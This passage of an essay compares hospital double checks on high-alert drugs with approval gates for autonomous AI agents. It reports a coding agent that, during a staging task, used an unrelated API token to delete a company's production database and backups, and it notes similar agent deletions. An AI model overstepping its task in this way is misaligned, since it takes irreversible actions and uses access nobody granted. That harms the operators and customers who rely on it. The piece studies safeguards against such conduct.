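# Which autonomous agent actions should require independent second verification

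## Agents, high-alert drugs and the second check

A double check is a second verification of the same item before anyone acts on it. In hospitals, for example, one nurse draws up a dose of insulin and a second nurse confirms the drug, the amount and the patient before the patient gets the injection. Hospitals don't have the staff to do this for every tablet, so they mostly keep double checks for drugs with which a single mistake can kill. Companies that run AI agents now have to make a similar decision about which actions to check. Their agents can delete data, pay invoices, publish text, change who has access to a system and, in medicine, order treatment. A second person or program should review some of these actions before they happen, but probably not most of them, because every check takes time and an agent that has to stop at each step is not much use.

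An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools, without a person directing each one. A chatbot returns text for the reader to act on, whereas an agent can itself search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains. Both use the same kind of language model, but in an agent, a surrounding program gives the model a list of tools and the format for requesting each one. The model writes a request, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something breaks. Each request to a program or service, such as one to delete a file or send a payment, is called a tool call.

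A tool call is only a short piece of text until the program runs it. This makes it a natural place for a second check, because the text specifies the action before anything has happened.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database those firms relied on, along with the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account of the damage the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

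The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch: its login details did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but by Crane's account it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of cloud storage. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves to an online service that a program has permission to give it commands. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains at Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, but it also carried authority to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" command with the ID of a volume, and Railway's system executed it without asking for confirmation. The deletion took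 nine seconds and erased both the production data and the volume's backups, which Railway kept on the volume itself.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

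Railway was eventually able to restore the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Those 30 minutes must be counted from when the two made direct contact, since Crane had flagged the loss to Cooper on X within ten minutes of it. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company also keeps off-site disaster backups and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the interface.

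Accounts of the case disagree about which credential the agent found. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was an AWS key, which would give access to Amazon's cloud. That is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Railway had reason to blame each other but both published the same command, addressed to Railway's own API. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on how to reconstruct losses that involve AI, also describes a Railway token and a single delete call. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes what looks like the same incident without naming the company, and reports the backups as permanently lost. That fits what Crane knew on the Saturday, before Railway recovered them.

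The founder and the cloud company differ over how much access the token needed to have. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, some of them limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, a token meant for managing web addresses could delete a company's records.

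Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Railway's staff explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. A week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a 48-hour window for undoing API deletions as well.

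Written instructions had not prevented the deletion. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user requests them, and described the deletion as a guess made without verifying that the volume belonged only to staging. Newspapers called this a confession. Live Science is rightly cautious about the word, because a language model composes such an apology from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it. The text is poor evidence of why the agent made the call, but better evidence of which rules it had been given. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* takes the quoted rules to be instructions that the agent had received, and Crane says they match Cursor's documented prompt and PocketOS's own project rules. So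 the agent made the call despite having the rules. Read literally, though, the rule covered only git, a program for tracking versions of code, and a storage volume at Railway is outside git. Crane concluded that prompts are only advisory, and that enforcement has to sit in the systems that receive the request.

One form of such enforcement is an approval gate, a mechanism outside the agent that holds an action until a second checker allows it. This agent could call Railway's API without passing through one. A gate would have saved the database if the checker had looked up the volume ID in the request. But the request gave no hint that the volume was in production, so a busy developer who saw it in the middle of a staging job could easily have approved it without looking up the ID.

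Similar incidents happened before and after the one at PocketOS. *SNARE* (2026), a paper on coding agents that overstep their task, cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. The deletion destroyed 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These incidents don't establish a failure rate, because nobody counts the deletions that went as intended. Given the timings, a person watching the screen would have had little chance to step in once either deletion had begun, so a check has to come before the call runs.

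### From prescription to patient

Medicine has had much longer to work out where a second check is needed. In a hospital, a drug reaches a patient in roughly four steps. First, a doctor or another prescriber orders it, choosing the drug, the dose, the route into the body and the timing. A pharmacist then reviews the order and dispenses the drug, which means releasing it for that patient or sending it to the ward. Next, a nurse or a pharmacy technician prepares the dose, such as by drawing it into a syringe or diluting it in a bag of fluid. Finally, a nurse gives it by mouth, by injection or through a pump that runs at a set rate, and records the dose as given.

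A second check can happen at any of these steps, and the checker verifies something different at each. A pharmacist reviewing an order judges whether it is appropriate for the patient, given their kidney function and other drugs. During preparation, a second nurse compares the syringe with the order or recalculates the dose. Matching the syringe to the order does not catch an error in the order itself. At the bedside, the checker confirms the patient's identity and the pump setting.

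People at later steps do catch mistakes from earlier ones, and *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU* measured how often nurses intercepted prescription errors. But when a nurse makes a mistake giving the drug, there is no later step at which someone could catch it. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* illustrates this with data from the newborn intensive care unit of Helsinki's university hospital, where staff filed 601 medication error reports in 2018 and 2019. Twenty-one of them concerned a wrong infusion rate, the speed at which a pump delivers a drug. Sixteen of the 21 errors arose when staff gave the drug, four in prescribing and one in documentation. Only one was a near miss, while two caused moderate harm and 14 minor harm. These are few cases from one ward, and staff set infusion rates at the bedside anyway, so the split would look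 different for, say, a wrong choice of drug.

An agent's work follows a similar but compressed sequence. A person gives an instruction, and the agent makes a plan, fills in the details of a tool call and sends it. At PocketOS the instruction was harmless, but the agent made a bad plan, to delete something to clear a login problem, and chose the wrong volume. The call went straight from the agent to the data, without a check like those a pharmacist or second nurse provides.

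### What puts a drug on the list

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American nonprofit devoted entirely to preventing medication errors, publishes a list that many hospitals start from when deciding which drugs need extra care. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines high-alert medications as drugs that bear a heightened risk of significant patient harm when used in error. The definition is based on the harm a mistake can cause, whether or not mistakes with these drugs are more common than with others.

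Among the standard examples of high-alert drugs, too much intravenous insulin can drive blood sugar down to a fatal level, and heparin, which keeps blood from clotting, can cause a patient to bleed to death. An overdose of an opioid such as morphine stops breathing, and concentrated potassium chloride, injected undiluted, stops the heart. David U, writing for ISMP's Canadian counterpart, contrasts this small group with the many medicines that are unlikely to harm anyone even when staff make a mistake with them. The difference is partly pharmacological. *Developing a medication safety self-assessment tool for high-alert medications in community pharmacies* cites a narrow therapeutic index, meaning a small gap between the dose that works and the dose that injures, as well as severe interactions and special handling requirements.

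People who use the list sometimes get the criterion wrong. *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, for example, adopted it as a list of drugs with an increased likelihood of errors, though ISMP does not claim that errors are more likely with these drugs. A hospital that ranked drugs by error count would tend to pick the ones it gives most often, and would assign second nurses to catch mistakes that hurt nobody. Ranking an agent's actions by how often they fail could cause the same problem, since a badly worded search is surely a more common mistake than a deleted database.

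ISMP published its first list of high-alert drugs in 1989 and notes that all six drugs on it are still listed. *Joint Commission IDs five high-alert meds* reports that ISMP's 1996 Benchmarking Project gathered data on serious medication errors from 161 health care organisations. Most of the errors that ended in death or serious injury involved one of five groups: insulin, opiates and narcotics, concentrated potassium for injection, intravenous anticoagulants such as heparin, and salt solutions stronger than 0.9%. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites a 1998 ISMP study in which insulin accounted for 11% of serious medication errors and heparin for 8.9%. These shares depend on both how dangerous an error with the drug is and how often hospitals give it, so insulin's share would fall if fewer patients needed it, even though each wrong dose would be as dangerous as before.

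That may be one reason why ISMP does not rely on counts alone. It also draws on reports to its national voluntary error-reporting programme, harmful errors in the published literature, surveys of practitioners and review by safety experts. For the 2024 edition, according to NABP, the American association of pharmacy boards, 100 pharmacists, nurses, pharmacy technicians and others considered whether each drug on the 2018 list still belonged there and suggested additions. That is a small group, and a survey of this kind also partly measures awareness. ISMP was pleased that respondents in 2023 were more likely to regard oxytocin and injectable potassium phosphate as high-alert, though neither drug had become more dangerous. The list is a collective judgement informed by evidence, and ISMP presents it as one.

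The main addition to ISMP's high-alert list in 2024 was tranexamic acid injection, a drug that controls bleeding, for example after childbirth. AHRQ PSNet's *ISMP's List of High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, cites survey results, error reports and expert review as the grounds for the addition. ISMP explains that operating and delivery rooms often store the drug next to anaesthetics in similar-looking vials. Occasionally someone picks up the wrong vial and injects tranexamic acid around the spinal cord, where it is a potent nerve poison. About half of those patients die, and nearly all the others suffer harm. Injected into a vein, the same drug is ordinary treatment, so the danger depends on both the drug and the route. Similarly, the command that disrupted PocketOS's weekend would have caused little trouble if the volume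 had really held only staging data. A list of drug names or tool names can therefore identify such hazards only roughly.

Lists also go out of date. Health PEI, the health authority of Prince Edward Island in Canada, adapted its *High-Alert Medication List* (2026) from ISMP's, and it treats any new drug in a listed class as high-alert until someone updates the list. Agents acquire new tools far faster than hospitals acquire new drugs, so a similar rule may be more useful to agent operators than to pharmacists.

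### What the listing calls for

ISMP asks for special safeguards on high-alert drugs, but these need not include a check by a second nurse. It suggests standardising how staff order, store, prepare and give the drug, improving access to information about it, limiting access to the drug itself, adding warning labels and automated alerts, and using redundancies such as double checks. Northeast Medical Group's *Safety matters* lists nine measures in use across its parent hospital system, including independent verification by a second person, fewer available concentrations, ready-to-use products, barcode scanning, pumps with built-in dose limits and restrictions on who may prescribe. For tranexamic acid, ISMP's *Three New Best Practices in the 2024-2025 Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices* starts with a barcode scan before staff give the drug and with premixed bags, which they cannot mistake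 for a vial of anaesthetic. Becker's Hospital Review's *3 new medication safety best practices for hospitals* reports that since 2022 ISMP has urged hospitals to combine numerous strategies across as many steps of the process as possible. ISMP has also long warned that a manual double check is not always the best choice for a listed drug.

Two of Railway's safeguards would fit into the same catalogue. The 48-hour delay on deletion, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS case, leaves time to notice a mistake. Tokens restricted to one project, which Railway offered before the case, limit access as a locked cabinet does. Neither safeguard involves a second checker, and the delay alone would probably have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption. A company with both might reasonably let an agent delete a staging volume without any check.

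Other actions are harder to undo. A payment may be gone by the time anyone notices, readers may already have copied a published document, and a patient cannot return an injected dose. Actions vary widely in how far they can be undone and in how much harm they do if they cannot be. Operators of agents face a problem that a hospital pharmacist would recognise. They must decide which actions have consequences bad enough, and safeguards weak enough, that an agent should have to wait for a second verification before it acts. They must also decide whether a person, another model or an ordinary program that looks up a volume ID should do the verifying.

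## What a check is and what makes it independent

Hospital staff use the phrase "double check" for several different procedures. *Double-checking medication administration* (Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues, 2013) cites a British study that recorded how paediatric nurses explained it. Forty per cent said that two nurses each do the task independently and then compare answers. Another 34% said that one nurse does the task and the other checks the work. One of these procedures can catch an error that the other misses, so anyone designing checks for an agent has to specify which one is required.

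### Comparing, calculating and judging

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, proposed a stricter vocabulary. They define a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of chemotherapy. A double check is the same comparison made twice, by any number of people. One nurse who compares the label with the prescription twice has done a double check. Two nurses who use the read-back method have also done one: the first reads the prescription aloud while the second looks at the label, and then the second reads the label aloud while the first looks at the prescription. A barcode scanner also performs a check, since it compares the drug with the order.

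Pfeiffer and colleagues distinguish calculations from checks, though hospitals often count calculations as checks. A nurse who works out a flow rate produces a new number, which they call generating information. If two nurses each work out the rate and then compare their results, they have made two calculations and one check.

In a plausibility review, a professional uses their own knowledge to judge whether something makes sense. For example, a nurse reading a prescription may realise, without checking a second document, that the drug needs to be diluted with a different fluid. Nurses do this all the time, though written procedures often leave it out.

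All of these activities have counterparts in an agent's work. When an agent is about to pay a supplier, a second program can make its own calculation of the amount by adding up the items on the invoice and applying the discount and tax. Before an agent deletes a volume, a person or program can compare the volume ID in the tool call with the one in the user's request. Someone who knows the system can also do a plausibility review by asking whether the deletion makes sense at all.

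Each activity misses certain errors. Recomputing a payment won't catch a fraudulent invoice, because the sum comes out the same. Comparing a deletion target with the request won't help if the user named the wrong volume. A plausibility review can easily miss two swapped digits, since a payment of $1,495 looks as sensible as one of $1,459. At PocketOS, a comparison would have caught the error, because nobody had requested a deletion. A plausibility review would probably have caught it too, if the reviewer had asked why a login problem called for deleting storage.

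Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that hospitals should hold plausibility reviews at a different time or place from checks. Comparing two labels takes attention but little thought, and they suspect that people can't switch quickly from that to critical thinking. Their evidence is a simulation by White and colleagues, in which nurses caught no more clinical decision errors when their bedside checklist included a question meant to prompt critical thinking.

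The checklist in ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* (2019) mixes comparison with judgement. It begins with comparisons to the order, such as whether this is the prescribed drug and dose, then covers whether the drug matches the patient's diagnosis and whether the dose suits their weight, age and laboratory results. ISMP wants these later questions included because checks without them tend to become a superficial routine. A single negative result from a simulation is weak evidence against that. For agents, though, an operator can easily separate the two by giving the comparison to an ordinary program and leaving only the judgement to a person.

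### Independent and primed checks

In ISMP's example of a bad check, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says to a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now knows what the syringe should contain and will tend to see it there. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits one's expectations and overlook what doesn't.

ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* (2019) defines an independent double check as one in which two people separately check the same parts of the work without knowing each other's results. In a primed double check, they work together, or one suggests what the other should find. For example, to check a nurse's insulin dose independently, a colleague would work out the dose from the order, read the syringe, and only then hear what the nurse had intended. ISMP adds that the two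 should settle any discrepancy before the patient gets the drug.

Engineers encountered priming long before this. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes an assembly plant where an inspector had to confirm that workers applied the right torque, or turning force, to certain parts. The rules required the inspector to look up the correct torque in his own instructions, watch the assembler apply it with a wrench that had a built-in meter, and say whether he agreed with the setting. In practice, the assembler called over a friend, who asked what the torque should be, and the assembler told him. The assembler then turned the wrench while looking back at the friend instead of at the meter, until the friend said it was fine.

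Swain and Guttmann estimated that the inspection would have caught 90% of wrong settings if both people had followed the rules. In practice, one person worked without any check, so a safety analyst who assumed the 90% rate would have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten.

An approval screen can prime a developer in much the same way. If it reads "Delete the unused staging volume?", the developer sees the agent's conclusion before any evidence. The check would be more independent if the screen first showed only the user's original request and the volume ID, then revealed the agent's description after the developer had looked up what the volume holds.

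Primed checks are common, partly because staff like them. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together and only a quarter considered independence essential. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, found that nurses used primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two of them to sign for each drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, cites observations in which only about 1% of checks were fully independent.

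How independent a check can be also depends on the checker's task. Pfeiffer and colleagues consider full independence possible for calculations, such as counting pills. The second person counts without knowing the first person's total and writes down the result before comparing the two numbers, so the first count can't influence the second.

A comparison can't be fully independent, because a nurse comparing a pump setting with a prescription has to read one first and will then expect to find the same number on the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that a good procedure can only limit this effect, by giving the checker as little advance knowledge as possible and discouraging them from trying to make sense of what they read. They suggest, for example, reading the digits from right to left. They think independence is unimportant for plausibility reviews, where the reviewer needs to draw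 on as much knowledge as possible and a quiet place without interruptions helps more.

*Double-Checking* (U, 2003) reprints a case from ISMP's newsletter in which a pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer, ten times too much. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068, but then misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068. The error got through at the comparison, not the calculation. The second pharmacist's correct answer may have made the misreading more likely, because he expected to see that number on the screen. A program that compares two numbers isn't affected by expectation, so if a person recalculates an agent's payment, software should compare the totals.

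Pfeiffer and colleagues propose dropping the term "primed check" and instead describing what each procedure does to limit confirmation bias. This makes sense, because every comparison involves some priming, but the term suggests that a check either has it or doesn't. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) similarly suggests that double checks on a real ward may never be truly independent, because the checker knows whose work it is and trusts some colleagues more than others.

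Still, the term describes something people can control. The nurse with the insulin and the inspector at the plant both heard the answer from the person whose work they were checking, and neither needed to. It seems better to keep "independent" for checks made without hearing the answer first, and to follow the advice of Pfeiffer and colleagues when writing procedures. An instruction to "do an independent double check" leaves staff to guess what to do, while "Work out the dose from the order before you look at the syringe" is much harder to misunderstand.

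### Errors that mislead everyone

A checker who has heard nothing from a colleague can still repeat that colleague's mistake if both work from the same confusing label. ISMP therefore distinguishes errors by where they come from. An endogenous error arises within one person, more or less at random, such as a slip in multiplication. Another person doing the same calculation will rarely make the same slip, so an independent check will probably catch it. An exogenous error comes from the person's surroundings, such as poorly designed packaging or a screen on which the decimal point is hard to see. The second person usually has to read the same package or screen and can easily make the same mistake.

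U, citing the Toronto professor John Senders, points out that two checks may not be independent even when two people do them separately. Hiding the first result from the second person removes one cause of shared mistakes, but both people can still misread the same bad label. U also advises getting rid of poor labelling and inconspicuous decimal points.

Koyama and colleagues write that independent checks can potentially reduce exogenous errors too, such as those from illegible text, as long as nobody primes the checker. But ISMP thinks that double checks often do worse on exogenous errors even when they are independent. Both could be right, depending on how the text misleads. If a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7, two people who read it separately may disagree and so learn that something is wrong. A checker who has already heard "seven" will probably see a 7. But if a label leads almost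 everyone to the same wrong reading, the two will agree and miss the error.

Agents can make both kinds of error. Swapping two digits in one payment is roughly an endogenous error, and a recalculation should expose it. A volume named "staging-backup" that actually holds production data can mislead both the agent and the developer who checks its work. So can a German invoice for 1.200 euros, which means twelve hundred. Unlike two nurses, whose slips are mostly unrelated because they have separate minds, two copies of the same AI model have the same training, so a mistake that starts inside the model may well recur in its checker.

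### How often both checkers miss the same error

Two checkers catch fewer errors between them when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one checker misses a share m1 of the errors and another misses a share m2. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given error is m1 × m2. If each misses 5% of errors, that is 0.25%, or 1 error in 400.

If their misses are related, the calculation also needs the correlation r between them. This number is 0 when the misses are unrelated and, for checkers with equal miss rates, 1 when they always miss the same errors. The formula is then:

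chance that both miss = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. An event with probability m has a standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, of √(m(1−m)). The correlation r between two events is the amount by which the chance of both happening exceeds m1·m2, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Multiplying r by that product therefore gives the extra chance that both happen.

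Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.25% of the time, or 1 in 400. With a fairly modest correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the chance that both miss rises to 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.01675, or about 1 in 60, so nearly seven times as many errors get through. The second checker then misses about a third of the errors the first missed, instead of one in 20.

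| Correlation r | Errors that both miss | Second checker's miss rate after the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 400 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 205 | 9.8% |
| 0.143 | 1 in 108 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 1 in 60 | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 38 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 100% |

Three of these correlations (0.05, 0.143 and 0.5) match what nuclear safety analysts call low, moderate and high dependence. These levels come from THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook for estimating the chance of human error. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that THERP's equations all fit one formula. If a person ordinarily fails at an action with probability k, their probability of failing after an earlier failure is a + (1−a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. When two checkers have the same miss rate, a equals r.

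Analysts have used these values for over four decades, but Yang and Park report that they never had a documented technical basis. Their preliminary estimates, for eight pairs of actions by student operators in a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate is based on only 12 to 16 trials, and every pair had at least one trial in which both actions failed, which probably raises the estimates. The estimates are also for one person failing twice, which may be quite different from one person missing another's error.

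Two checks can have correlated misses without any priming or bad label. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves this for methods of finding faults in software. Some faults are harder to find than others. A fault that one search has missed is probably one of the harder ones, so a second search is more likely to miss it too. If θ is the chance that a method misses a particular fault, the chance that two separate searches with that method both miss it is θ². Averaged over all faults, θ² exceeds the square of the average θ by the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find, which is unlikely.

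For example, suppose that 90% of errors are easy to catch and 10% are hard, and that each checker misses 1% of the easy errors and 41% of the hard ones, or 5% overall. If two checkers work separately and never communicate, both will miss 0.01% of the easy errors and about 17% of the hard ones. Overall, they both miss 1 error in 59, almost the same as at r = 0.3.

The result is more encouraging for two different methods. Littlewood and colleagues show that if one method is good at finding the faults the other tends to miss, the correlation can be negative, and the pair will then miss fewer faults than two unrelated searches would. Pairing a program that compares volume IDs with a person who asks whether the deletion makes sense might come close to this, but adding a second developer who reads the same approval screen as the first probably won't.

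An experiment in an electronics plant gives a rough idea of how large the correlation can be. According to Swain and Guttmann, Harris and Chaney found that a first inspection caught 45% of the defects, and each of the next two caught about 15% more. If the second inspection had been as good as the first and its misses unrelated to the first's, it would have caught 45% of the remaining 55%, or about 25% of all defects. The shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge, so Swain and Guttmann expected second checkers to do worse in everyday work. For routine tasks, they advised analysts to give no credit for more than two checkers.

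### The claim that a check catches 95% of errors

ISMP writes that independent double checks can detect up to 95% of errors, so adding one can cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. U reprints an older version of this calculation, in which a pharmacy makes errors in 5% of prescriptions and misses 5% of those errors when checking, leaving errors in 0.25% of prescriptions.

The multiplication is sound if the check misses 5% of the errors that this hospital makes. If the checker tends to repeat the first person's mistakes, the miss rate will be higher. The problem is that ISMP applies a 95% detection rate from pharmacies to other settings. Pharmacy Times (2003) gives a range of 93% to 97% for studies in which researchers planted errors in simulated orders and medication carts. Other studies that ISMP lists found much lower rates, including 58% for drug errors in anaesthesia and 15% for wrong-patient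 errors when the nurses' checklist had no prompt to verify identity.

The claim assumes that a hospital's errors are about as easy to catch as the ones in those pharmacy studies. If confusing labels caused half of the 10% error rate, and the check caught only half of those errors, the remaining error rate would be 2.75%, more than five times the rate ISMP calculated.

Relying on a check assumes that the checker stays alert when errors are rare. Swain and Guttmann cite studies in which industrial inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects, with the lower rates where 1% of items or fewer were defective. If an agent made a bad deletion once in a thousand calls, its checker would have very little reason to expect one.

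The person must also actually do the check, and do it properly. Swain and Guttmann put the miss rate at 10% for ordinary checking with a checklist and 20% without one. They assumed 50% for a person who reads the instructions aloud while also checking a partner's work, and only 1% for a checker who takes their own measurements. If the original work had a 10% error rate, these checks would leave error rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 0.1% respectively. The estimates are extrapolated from factory inspection and weapons production, so the exact values deserve little trust, but it makes sense that a checker who takes measurements will do better than one who watches.

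Finally, the first person may take less care when someone else will check the work, and the sum leaves this out. Swain and Guttmann regard this worry as a misconception, because the extra errors would have to outnumber the ones the check catches. If the check catches 90% of errors, the first person would have to make ten times as many to cancel it out, which seems unlikely. But if it catches only half, twice as many would be enough.

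An operator can measure the detection rate for its own agent by planting known errors among the agent's tool calls, much as the pharmacy researchers did with orders. The planted errors should include misleading volume names and ambiguous invoices as well as swapped digits. Ideally they would also be about as rare as real errors, but the test would then require a lot of checking. If real errors occur once in a thousand calls, a checker would have to review about 100,000 calls to encounter 100 planted errors.

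## What trials and ward studies of double checks found

Some researchers test double checks by planting errors in simulated drug rounds and counting how many the nurses notice. Others follow nurses on real wards and compare doses that got a second check with doses that didn't. In a simulation, the researchers know every planted error and can randomly assign second checkers, but the nurses know that no patient can come to harm. On a ward, nurses partly choose which doses get a second check, so a difference in errors may reflect differences between the nurses or the doses more than any effect of the check.

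### Two reviews and a reply

Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, searched six databases for studies published up to October 2010. They found 16 articles, most of which asked nurses and other staff what they thought of double checks. Only three were purely quantitative, and only one of those was a randomised trial on real wards. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to support or refute the practice.

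The only trial took place in an Australian geriatric hospital in 1992. On one ward, nurses gave drugs in pairs for 23 weeks and then alone for another 23. A second ward did the reverse, and a third used pairs throughout. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two, a statistically significant drop of 29%, but both rates are implausibly low. Trained observers who followed nurses around a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 recorded more than 700 errors per 1,000 doses of the drugs that required a double check. Different definitions explain some of this gap, but the 1992 researchers surely missed most of the errors on their wards, and nobody knows whether the second nurse affected those.

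At Glasgow's children's hospital, pharmacy staff reported 18 dispensing errors in the 22 months before they began double-checking every drug and 21 in the 43 months afterwards, a fall from 9.8 to 6 a year. With so few errors, chance could produce a fall of that size, and Alsulami and colleagues suspect that staff left many errors unreported. Of the 195 errors of all kinds in the hospital's reports, 130 had got past a double check. That proportion doesn't show that the checks worked badly, because if a hospital double-checks nearly every dose, most of its errors will have got past a double check however good the checks are.

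Crews at an ambulance service in the American Midwest later adopted a team cross-check, and their average monthly rate of drug errors was 49% lower in the 27 months that followed than before the change. But there was no comparison with a similar service that made no change, so other events in those years could explain some or all of the drop.

Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies for their 2020 review and rated three as good quality. One of the three only recorded how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. Of the other two, the reviewers counted one as showing a significant link between double checks and fewer errors, and the other as showing no link. They judged the evidence insufficient to conclude that double checks lower error rates or reduce harm.

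ISMP published a reply in September 2019, soon after the review appeared online, and counted both good studies as positive. In one, observers in Finland followed 32 nurses who gave 1,058 doses to 122 patients, and the odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked. The other, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), was a simulation. Since the Finnish association was strong, Koyama's team presumably counted the simulation as negative. Either reading of the simulation is defensible, because nurses faced two planted errors and only one error gave a clear result.

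ISMP also pointed out that all seven studies in the review that tested effectiveness found fewer errors with double checks. This agreement would be more persuasive if the studies were stronger, since studies that share a bias can easily agree. For instance, one Australian hospital that switched from double to single checks had five error reports in seven months with double checks and four in a similar period with single checks. These counts don't support a conclusion in either direction.

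A better objection in ISMP's reply is that more than half of the studies tested double checks on all types of drugs, while ISMP recommends them only for a few high-alert ones. Only two of the 13 studies looked at selective double checks. A hospital therefore can't tell from Koyama's review whether to double-check intravenous insulin.

### Errors planted in simulations

Douglass and colleagues had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated adult with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They randomly assigned 21 pairs to double-check and 22 to use single checks. All of the double-checking pairs noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-check pairs, according to ISMP's summary. Far fewer noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, 33% of the double-checking pairs and 9% of the single-check pairs.

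The vial result is too large to attribute to chance. The dose result is less certain. It rests on seven of 21 pairs against two of 22, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7% of the time. But four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which probably made the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

The second nurse sometimes made things worse by falsely reassuring a first nurse who suspected an error, or by hurrying them along. ISMP describes cases where the reassurance came from a more experienced colleague. Such cases lower the count of detected errors, but the count doesn't show how often the second nurse talked the first out of a correct suspicion.

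A smaller simulation at a British children's hospital had similar overall results. Its 21 nurses gave medicines both alone and in pairs, in scenarios that included prescribing errors and drugs the patient should not be given. They caught 49 of 76 problems (64%) when working alone and 37 of 42 (88%) when working in pairs.

The Toronto simulation by White and colleagues, in which the prompt to think critically failed, tested how to improve the second nurse's check. Every participant was a second checker, so it doesn't show whether adding one helps. Ten chemotherapy nurses each checked 14 infusion pumps that an actor playing a colleague had programmed. They used their unit's existing checklist for half of the pumps and a revised one for the rest. Both checklists mentioned the patient's armband, but only the revised one had a separate item for comparing the armband's name and record number with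 the drug label. Nurses caught 16 of 20 wrong-patient errors with that item and three of 20 without it.

The revised checklist also had a large "STOP!" sign and a question about whether the order made sense, but nurses caught none of the 30 clinical decision errors with either list. The revised checklist helped a great deal only where it told nurses which two things to compare. An approval screen for an agent's deletion should probably ask the developer to look up which environment the volume belongs to, because "Confirm that this action is safe" resembles the general prompt that failed in Toronto.

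White's team also tried to make the check more independent. Nurses had been looking at the prescription before the pump, so they knew what number to expect. The team reordered the checklist to match the pump's screens, so that nurses would copy down the settings first. The detection rate for programming errors was 90% with the old list and 80% with the new one, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the confirmation bias to a later step. Nurses now read the pump without expectations, but when they compared their notes with the prescription, they could still see what they expected to see. This fits the argument by Pfeiffer and colleagues that no comparison can be fully independent.

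### Insulin at Cleveland Clinic

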